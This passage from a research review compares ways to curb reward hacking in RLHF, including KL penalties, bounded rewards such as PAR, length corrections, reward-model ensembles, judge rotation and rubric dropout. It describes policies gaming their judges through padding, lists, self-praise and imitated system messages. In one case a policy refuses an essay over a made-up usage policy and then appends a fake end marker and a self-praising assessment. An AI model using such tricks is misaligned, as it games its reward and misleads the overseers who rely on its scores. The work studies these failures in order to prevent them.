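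| Length penalty per 100 tokens | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Raised the curve, but less than the length head did |
| Length head | Weight of 1 on both extra losses | Highest curve at 210 tokens and above |

The KL penalty behaved as the formula predicts, holding back length and quality together. With reward clipping switched on, changing β made little difference.

Clipping also behaved roughly as expected. A suitable limit helped, but in the ReMax runs a limit of 1 kept the policy from learning well, because it removed the reward for better answers along with the reward for exploits. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing the limit. PPO's own clipping setting, which only restricts how fast the policy changes, could also shift the best scores by around 2.5 points. Any comparison of remedies therefore has to hold such settings fixed or tune them equally for each remedy.

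A length penalty can cancel a linear bias only while their rates match, and *ODIN* points out that the relation between reward and length shifts during training. The length head has a similar weakness because it stays fixed after learning from preference data.

In the main comparison, the ordinary reward model received more tuning, including runs with clipping and length penalties. A curve built from the best runs tends to rise with the number of runs, so the extra tuning should have favoured the ordinary model, but the length head still did better. However, such a curve shows what a method can achieve with good settings and a well-chosen checkpoint, and gives little information about how a typical run turns out.

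Human raters agreed with GPT-4. Eight college students compared policies trained with the length head to length-penalized policies that wrote answers of similar length. They preferred the length head's policies at all three lengths tested, and by a wider margin for longer answers. Their guidelines asked them to value brevity, so they were not entirely neutral.

The researchers also ran four benchmarks of reasoning, reading, general knowledge and truthfulness. Scores stayed close to the starting model's, except on TruthfulQA, where they rose from 32.7 to about 34.6 with the length head and 33.9 without it. These benchmarks can detect a loss of ability, but they don't measure whether the policy became more confident, more flattering or more heavily formatted once length no longer raised its reward.

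### Caps and bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared a length head with several ways of limiting or rescaling the reward. Their own method, Preference as Reward or PAR, passes the reward through a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward for a response by the starting model to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response beats the old one. It rises steeply at first and then levels off below 1, which makes it a soft cap.

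The phrase "Yes, you are right." has a theoretical bonus of 1.39. By our calculation, the sigmoid shrinks this bonus to 0.30 for a response otherwise equal to the reference, and to 0.04 for one already 3 points better. It compresses rewards for genuine improvement in the same way.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO for one pass through the data. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model and the average response length on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. It also gives the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. DeepSeek-V3 graded both benchmarks.

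| Reward used in training | Win rate | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unmodified | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardized with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| ODIN's quality head | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularized reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
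| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means that the policy had broken down completely. With the unmodified reward, it wrote, for example, strings of aerospace terms with little meaning. This failure is much cruder than a closing line of self-praise spreading through its responses, and a mitigation that prevents it may not stop a subtler exploit.

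The limits used in clipping follow the running mean, so they rise as the policy's rewards increase. Clipping's failure therefore may not apply to fixed caps. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues set fixed ceilings on the reward, and lower ceilings reduced the hacking. A planted-bias test of capping should use a fixed limit, or report moving limits as a different remedy.

In the same experiments, raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, whereas in *ODIN* a larger β lowered the win score. The rise and fall of the gold score may explain the difference. A stronger penalty helps a run that would otherwise go far past the peak, but hurts one that would have stopped before reaching it.

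The length head did worse here than in its original test, and its policy wrote the longest responses of all. The KL weight doesn't explain the difference, since the 0.005 used here lies within the range of the original sweep. But this test used a different base model and different preference data, and it tried only one setting and one final checkpoint for the length head, with no search for the best combination. The result shows that removing a reward model's correlation with length doesn't guarantee control over the length of the policy's responses, but it doesn't show that length heads usually fail.

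PAR succeeded even though the exponential formula implies that, with β at 0.005, a shortcut worth only 0.1 after the sigmoid would take over completely at the optimum. PAR probably works by slowing the policy's progress at high rewards and keeping training stable, so that the run ends long before the optimum. Its win rate stayed high during a second pass through the data, while those of the two next-best methods declined. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint and mainly lengthens the period in which checkpoints are good.

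The benefit was smaller under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unmodified reward and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the unmodified reward did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO has no *critic*, the second model that PPO uses to predict rewards, which becomes unstable when rewards are very large. Group normalization may be another reason, since it undoes much of the compression when the responses in a group have similar rewards.

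Bounding the reward reduced the growth in response length but did not eliminate it. Training with PAR made responses about a third longer than the starting model's, while training on the unmodified reward more than doubled their length. The experiments tracked no other feature of style.

### Length corrections after ODIN

To correct length biases that aren't linear, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly for short responses, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly at the end. They then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with this curve, alternating between the two models every eight steps.

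Their method made the reward model less accurate on pairs where the longer response had won and more accurate on the others. They argue that this is progress, even though overall accuracy fell slightly. The longer response won in 58% of their test pairs, so a judge that always picked the longer response would score 58%. Part of an ordinary reward model's accuracy may also come from favoring longer responses, so a small fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a length correction has damaged the judge.

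*ODIN* showed a higher win score at matched lengths, and later work reports similar gains. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won 54.3% of comparisons against its baseline on Arena-Hard. The advantage is modest, but the grader's preference for length can't explain it, because the policy's responses were less verbose.

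Fein and colleagues found signs of overcorrection in reward models whose developers had already trained them against length bias. They applied a further correction, using a linear probe to find and remove length information inside the model. This changed the rewards of short responses by less than 10%, but in one model it changed those of long responses by up to 20%. In that model, the rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Applying a standard length correction without first measuring the judge's bias could make the bias worse.

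### Length penalties in recent training runs

Length penalties shortened responses in an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each rate. The nonzero rates are at least 40 times the highest in the ODIN sweep, but the two reward models use different scales, so we can't tell how much stronger the penalty was.

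Penalties have worked less well in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), adding a length penalty to repeated rounds of DPO shortened responses only to a limited extent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse. It also reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, so planted-bias experiments with small policies may overstate how readily large ones would exploit length.

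*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on the response's length relative to the rest of its group, instead of subtracting a fixed penalty per token. Under ordinary GRPO, the average response of Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the multiplier, it stayed at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Extra length can't explain the higher score, since length barely changed, but the grader may have rewarded other changes in style.

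In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the same method under stronger compression and did find a trade-off. They trained two models for 1,000 steps and adjusted each method until responses were roughly 30% shorter than when training on the reward model alone. The average scores cover instruction following (IFBench), hard prompts and creative writing.

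| Training | Qwen3-4B: average score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: average score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 | 53.0 |
| Reward model only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 | 40.1 |
| Length multiplier | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 | 36.6 |
| Length adjustment added to the reward | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 | 37.3 |
| Length bonus added to the advantage | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 | 39.0 |

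The two methods that put length into the reward kept only 68% to 76% of the gain in average score. Training on the reward model alone had lengthened responses by only about 10%, but all three methods in the comparison ended with responses about a quarter shorter than the starting model's. Some of the lost quality may come from making answers so short, and a milder penalty might reduce the loss.

The average also does not show that GLM-4.7-Flash's IFBench score fell 13 points when the model was trained on the reward model alone, without any length method. Each length method lowered the score a little further. The researchers did not measure confidence or flattery.

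Weng and colleagues attribute the lost quality to advantages changing sign when length is added to the reward. Suppose four responses score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, and the one with 0.64 is 50 tokens longer than the group's average. A penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens moves it from 0.01 above the mean to 0.04 below, so training discourages a response it would otherwise have encouraged. When they applied the length multiplier to stored groups of responses, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign with finely graded rewards, and 0.3% did when the same rewards were reduced to two values.

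The alternative computes advantages from the reward model's scores alone, then adds a bonus to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage response. The bonus cannot change the sign of any advantage, and the policies kept 98% to 102% of the gain in average score.

This approach relies on the judge's scores to measure quality. If a planted length bias gives a padded answer a positive advantage, the bonus for shorter answers can only make that answer relatively less attractive, and training still reinforces it. An ordinary length penalty can make the advantage negative, which in this case corrects the judge's mistake. The method that preserved the most quality could therefore be a weak defence against a strongly biased judge. An experiment with a planted length bonus could test this directly.

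## Experiments with several judges

Ensembles and judge rotation, the two remaining remedies, depend on judges having different flaws. In the earlier calculation, averaging five judges held self-praise to 2.7% when one was biased and gave no protection when all five were. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they plant a bias in one judge and train a policy against the whole ensemble. They have instead trained policies against judges with natural flaws and measured quality with a stronger judge or known answers, so the evidence is mostly about how often judges share flaws.

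### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most careful early study, in 2023, with reward models that are small by current standards. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. A *pretrain ensemble* consists of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. A *fine-tune ensemble* consists of five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

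The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on held-out preference data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty.

Each reward model can have its own constant offset for a prompt. These offsets don't matter when the scores are combined by taking the mean, but with the minimum, a reward model with a low offset would always give the lowest score, and the other models' scores would have no effect. The researchers therefore added a small loss term that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

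The experiments compared four ways of combining the ensemble members' scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences were small, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. What the members had in common mattered more than how their scores were combined. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with best-of-N selection and the largest reward models, the average single reward model produced summaries that beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. A fine-tune ensemble using the mean raised this to 87.3%, and a pretrain ensemble raised it to 90%.

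A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, graded those comparisons. In reinforcement learning, its scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. A prompted PaLM-2 model, which was not trained on the preference data, detected more hacking than the larger reward model did, probably because the larger model had learned some of the same flaws from the data.

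Even pretrain ensembles left several exploits untouched:

- Policies trained to be helpful answered in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training, lists made up roughly half of the responses under three of the five reward models, and roughly half under the ensemble as well.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post.
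- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

In the list example, averaging did not pull the policy towards the two members with a weaker preference for lists. This is less surprising given that the other three members still supply most of the bonus for lists, and training can amplify what remains. Counting lists in the preference data would not have revealed the problem in advance. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline responses but extrapolate in the same way to responses unlike their training data, which reinforcement learning leads the policy to produce.

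### Random noise and shared bias

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They followed the gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, proxy reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments, they flipped a random 25% of preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They used fine-tune ensembles of five reward models, trained on identical data with different seeds, and combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

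With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented any fall in the gold score. The mean did so only when the labels were clean. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the fall in the gold score, but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. So the main practical benefit of an ensemble under PPO may be that a much weaker KL penalty is enough.

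Flipping labels is a deliberate flaw, but it differs from a planted bias. Suppose raters prefer a certain answer 90% of the time. After a quarter of the labels flip, the data favour that answer 70% of the time, and the score difference that fits the data shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85 but still points the right way. Answers with a feature unrelated to quality are still preferred 50% of the time, so the feature earns no bonus on average. It can earn one only if the flipped labels in a finite dataset happen to favour it.

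The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred responses in the experiment described earlier. Five reward models trained on those data should each learn a bonus of around 1.39 for it. The mean and minimum of the five bonuses would then both be around 1.39, with almost no variance to penalize. Coste and colleagues point out that taking the minimum prevents over-optimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but there may be no such model when the same regular pattern is in every model's training data.

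Their five reward models also shared the same flipped labels, so the success of the ensembles suggests that each member fitted the noise differently. Members are less likely to differ in how they fit a consistent phrase. The gold judge both supplied the labels and graded the results, so any bias it had counted as quality. The design therefore could not have revealed the kind of shared flaw that Eisenstein and colleagues found with human preference data.

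### A panel from three developers

Prompted judges from different developers should differ more than five copies of T5 do. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether they differ enough. Zhou had the policy, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school mathematics problems without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers to study. The policy then judged its own answers without seeing a solution, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. A hidden check compared every final answer with the known one.

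During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to judges from two other model families, which were not used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. We calculated the last row by multiplying the three individual rates.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
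|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel, where all three must accept | 44% | 55% |
| Panel, if the judges erred independently | 24% | 47% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Its average over three runs after training was 65%. Even in the best run, the panel accepted only about 64% of the correct answers, so it could hardly distinguish them from wrong ones.

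The last row separates the effect of the judges erring together from the effect of each judge being too lenient. Before training, the judges' tendency to err together nearly doubled the panel's error rate, from 24% to 44%. After training, most of the problem was that each judge was too lenient, since independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

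Zhou explains the joint errors by a shared signal: a judge that sees only a finished answer scores how plausible it looks, and the same answers look plausible to every judge. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the three judges' chances of accepting a given wrong answer. If all three chances rise with the answer's plausibility, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

$$\overline{q_1 q_2 q_3} \ge \overline{q_1}\cdot\overline{q_2}\cdot\overline{q_3}$$

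where a bar marks the average over all wrong answers. The left side is the panel's error rate and the right side is the rate for fully independent judges. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90% of them, while it accepts 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. Three independent judges would jointly accept 12.5%, but these three accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 73%. The same reasoning covers any rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection, such as a majority vote.

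Training on the panel's own verdict raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs, and did not change accuracy. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Taking the minimum was among the strongest remedies in the earlier calculation, but that calculation assumed that at least one judge was unbiased.

Zhou's main setting is extreme because about 80% of the answers were wrong, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed that share. When the policy could reason in writing, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. In a repetition with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs with the same settings showed hacking, so a single run without hacking is weak evidence that a remedy worked.

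Changing what the judge did worked far better than adding judges. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The second method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match. In a test on programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slightly easier to exploit. Zhou leaves open-ended responses, which have no single answer to match, to future work.

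Other results suggest that judges' errors are commonly too generous rather than too strict. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers. This imbalance is mild, and it also depends on how many wrong answers the test contained. The imbalance was much greater in *Rubric Dropout*. At step 600, its training judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave credit where the gold judge did not on 35% to 54% of all criteria, and the reverse happened on at most 3.1%.

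### Deceiving the gold judge as well

Errors that judges share can undermine both a remedy and the measurement of its effect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out their own reasoning first. The researchers then trained three policies, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

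All the policies trained against judges without reasoning hacked them. The training judge's scores mostly reached the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges generally delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which we would call a success if we went by the scores alone.

The responses were useless. In one example, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused to write an essay about habits for success, citing a made-up usage policy. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended and an assessment praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

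The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of responses. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on its hard prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard ones. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so they may have more in common than two randomly chosen judges. But the judges used in training were Qwen models, so the exploit did transfer from one developer's models to another's.

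The self-praise in these responses resembles the shortcut that CHERRL plants. The ensemble calculation assumed that the four unbiased judges do not reward self-praise. If ordinary judges already reward it a little, averaging will dilute a planted bonus for self-praise less than calculated. A planted preference for the word "empower" would probably be a cleaner test of whether averaging works.

The result depended on the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without that reasoning, the policies hacked them in the ordinary way and the gold score stayed low. Yet the two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on test data, scoring 85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement. The small judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning probably learned its weaknesses too, so exploits that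 worked on them also worked on the gold judge. A gold judge is therefore a poor check on a judge it helped to train.

### Rotating judges in evaluation

The clearest argument for rotating judges comes from evaluation, where nothing is trained on the scores. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a fixed number of judge calls when some judges are stricter than others. It treats a score as the sum of the panel's average score for the model, the difficulty of the question, variation between responses to that question, the judge's leniency, and a remainder. A judge's leniency is its average difference from the panel, so the leniencies of all the judges add up to zero.

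Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions and allows $B$ judge calls for each. The table gives the variance of the final score, multiplied by $nB$. It leaves out the effect of question difficulty, which is the same in every row. Here $\sigma_\beta^2$ is the variance between responses, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variance in leniency and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the remaining variance. We calculated the last column from Zhu and colleagues' estimates for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench.

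| Use of the calls | Variance, times $nB$ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All five judges score each response | $5\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | 2.82 |
| One randomly drawn judge per response | $\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | 2.70 |
| Judges take turns, one per response | $\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | 1.75 |

Using all five judges on each response cancels their differences in leniency, but it leaves only a fifth as many responses for the same number of calls. Drawing a judge at random for each response allows more responses, but lenient judges may come up too often by luck. Having the judges take turns avoids both problems. With five calls per question, taking turns reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random draws, depending on the model tested. The benchmark put the wrong model first 20% of the time when judges took turns, compared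 with 33% with random draws and 51% with a single judge.

This argument doesn't carry over to training. In GRPO, if one judge scores all the responses to a prompt, subtracting the group's mean already removes that judge's leniency. The policy can still exploit a judge's preference for certain responses over others. Zhu and colleagues put such preferences into the remainder, which having judges take turns does not cancel. Taking turns within a group would do harm. If one judge scores 0.2 higher than another and each scores half of the group, half of the responses gain 0.2 regardless of their quality. Training should therefore change judges only between groups.

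A regular cycle would also have little advantage over random draws in a long run. Over 100 steps, random draws from five judges select the biased one about 20 times, give or take 4, and a cycle selects it exactly 20 times. Neither schedule affects a bias that all the judges share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in evaluation, since their method uses the panel's average as its reference.

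### Rotating judges in training

A set of baselines in *LASeR* comes closest to a controlled test of rotation in training. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses from Llama-3-8B, ranked them with reward models and trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. They compared several ways of using four reward models, each with 7 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

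| Reward models used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, averaged over the four choices | 73.62% |
| The one with the best RewardBench score | 74.87% |
| All four, with averaged scores | 73.65% |
| All four, keeping the pairs they agree on most | 75.41% |
| One at a time, drawn at random for each batch | 74.74% |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | 74.95% |
| One at a time, chosen by *LASeR* | 76.32% |

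Both forms of rotation did about as well as the best single reward model and over a point better than averaging the scores. An experimenter who doesn't know which reward model is best could therefore rotate them with little loss of accuracy. But the benchmarks have known answers and would not detect increasing self-praise or padding. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether rotation prevents hacking, although it does show that models can still learn under rotation.

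Rotation looks weaker on open-ended prompts. GPT-4o preferred responses from *LASeR*'s policy to those from the policy trained with randomly rotated reward models 78% of the time, and to those from the policy trained with the best single reward model 56% of the time. This suggests that random rotation did worse than the best single reward model, though the comparison is indirect.

*LASeR*'s selection rule could backfire against a planted bias. After each batch, it gives the chosen reward model more credit the lower the training loss was, and the loss is low when the policy easily learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. A judge that pays a large bonus for an obvious feature produces rankings that are easy to learn, so the rule might select the biased judge more often than chance would. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method copes well with noisy reward models, but this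 may not hold for a planted bias, since noise makes rankings harder to learn. They also warn that results may suffer if the pool contains only weak or biased reward models. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) goes further and tries to pick the most reliable reward model for each pair of responses, combining what it learned from earlier preference data with feedback during DPO training.

A cheaper option is to keep one judge and rotate its instructions, as AgentTune does. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a defence against reward hacking but gives no measurement of its effect. No published training run appears to compare rotating prompted judges or their prompts with keeping them fixed.

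Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against relying on prompts alone. After their policy had found a trick that fooled the gold judge, they changed the format, content and structure of the judge's prompt, and even added rules against that specific trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. Rotating prompts from the start of training might have made the trick harder for the policy to discover.

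### Dropping criteria at random

Of the methods that have been properly tested, *Rubric Dropout* is the closest to rotation, but it changes the criteria and keeps the same judge. At each training step, it removes a random fraction of the criteria in a prompt's rubric, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, for the same reason that one judge should score a whole group. Dropping criteria requires no extra judge calls, because the judge already grades every criterion in a single call.

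Dropout doesn't lower an exploit's average reward relative to honest work. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 0.6, one on a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.3. But the single-criterion lead is either 0 or 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.30, while the broader lead has a standard deviation of only 0.12. This extra noise may slow the learning of narrow exploits more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition for the method, not as an established explanation.

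Group normalization, which their calculation leaves out, could protect more directly. If the responses are otherwise tied, the one that exploits a criterion gets the same advantage whenever that criterion is present and none when it is absent. Dropping half of the criteria then halves the average push towards the exploit, much as rotation weakens the push from one biased judge.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the models on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows the average gold score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600, by which time the untreated 8-billion-parameter runs were well past their peaks.

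| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

No dropout run scored below its control, and the largest gain was 7 points, on ResearchQA. Scores on the training task hardly changed. But dropout only slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter science run without dropout peaked at 67.5% before falling to an average of 50.4%, and the run with 50% dropout fell from 69.8% to 57.4%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better policy than training on with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when there is no gold judge to show when to stop.

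Most of the results come from single runs, and the one repeated experiment gave noticeably different scores. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, no better than the control without dropout. This 3-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than any of the other gains in medicine. The researchers recommend dropout rates of 30% to 50%, based on medical runs in which rates from 20% to 50% gained between 0.4 and 2.0 points and a rate of 60% lost 0.5. The evidence for that range is also weak, because these differences are smaller than the gap between the two identical runs. The science results are more convincing, because the 8-billion-parameter policy gained 6.4 points at one dropout rate and 7.0 at the other.

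They also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. Its gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the untreated medical run. The researchers suspect that such criteria are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit. That is plausible, but this 1.2-point gap is also smaller than the difference between the two repeated runs.

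Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If two criteria both reward good organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. With three such criteria, the figure is 12.5%. In general, if each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, a requirement stated in $r$ criteria disappears with probability $f^r$. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria in advance and drops each group as a unit, which restores the probability to $f$. The researchers grouped the criteria by wording, using a model that measures how similar two texts are.

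At the same 50% rate, block dropout had a gold score 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. It also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The largest gain, 2.8 points, comes from the medical policy with repeated runs and compares the later run of each method. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. Six results in the same direction are still encouraging, but the average benefit is probably smaller than 2.8 points.

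### A bias that reaches every criterion

CHERRL adds its bonus after the judge has graded the rubric. Dropping criteria would leave that bonus in place at every step, so a test of dropout needs a bias that acts through the criteria. For example, self-praise could lead the judge to credit some criteria that the response doesn't meet. If the rubric had 30 equally weighted criteria, dropout would remove 15 of the 30 at each step.

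| Criteria wrongly credited | Average gain, full rubric | Average gain, half dropped | Steps with some gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | over 99.9% |

Dropout can interrupt an exploit that depends on one criterion, but an exploit that works on ten is still rewarded at practically every step. A claim to have met every requirement seems likely to work on many criteria, since it could influence the judge's verdict on any of them.

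Block dropout would help only if the affected criteria fell into the same group. Self-praise might earn credit for both a criterion about dosage and one about tone, but grouping criteria by wording would separate them. Grouping them by the judge's verdicts could put them together, because both would tend to be credited in the same responses. *Rubric Dropout* tested this kind of grouping on stored verdicts. Among criteria on which the responses differed, the average correlation between a dropped criterion and its closest remaining match fell from 0.41 to 0.07. The researchers have not trained a policy this way. If a bias affected every criterion strongly enough, all of them would end up in one group, and dropping that group would leave no criteria for computing the reward.

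## Experiments in which pressure moved to another flaw

Whether suppressing one flaw pushes a policy towards another depends on both the policy and the judge, as the calculation with two closing lines showed. Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in real training. They wrote down which loophole they expected the policy to exploit if another was blocked, then blocked single loopholes. Lamparth and colleagues penalized length and measured what else changed. They also re-tested two published corrections for length bias.

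### Which flaw comes first

Lyu and colleagues planted habits in the policy rather than biases in the judges, whose natural flaws they left unchanged. The task was mathematics with whole-number answers, and each judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. The researchers drew on earlier work for 14 patterns of worthless response that such judges sometimes accept. These include bare punctuation, claims of authority, unproven assertions that the answer is correct, imitations of a system message, and the opening words of a solution with no solution after them.

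The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote such responses only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with examples of each pattern. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage.

They then measured each pattern's *exposure*, which is the rate at which the policy produces the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step had 256 responses, so at the start of training the policy can expect

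$$256 \times p \times f$$

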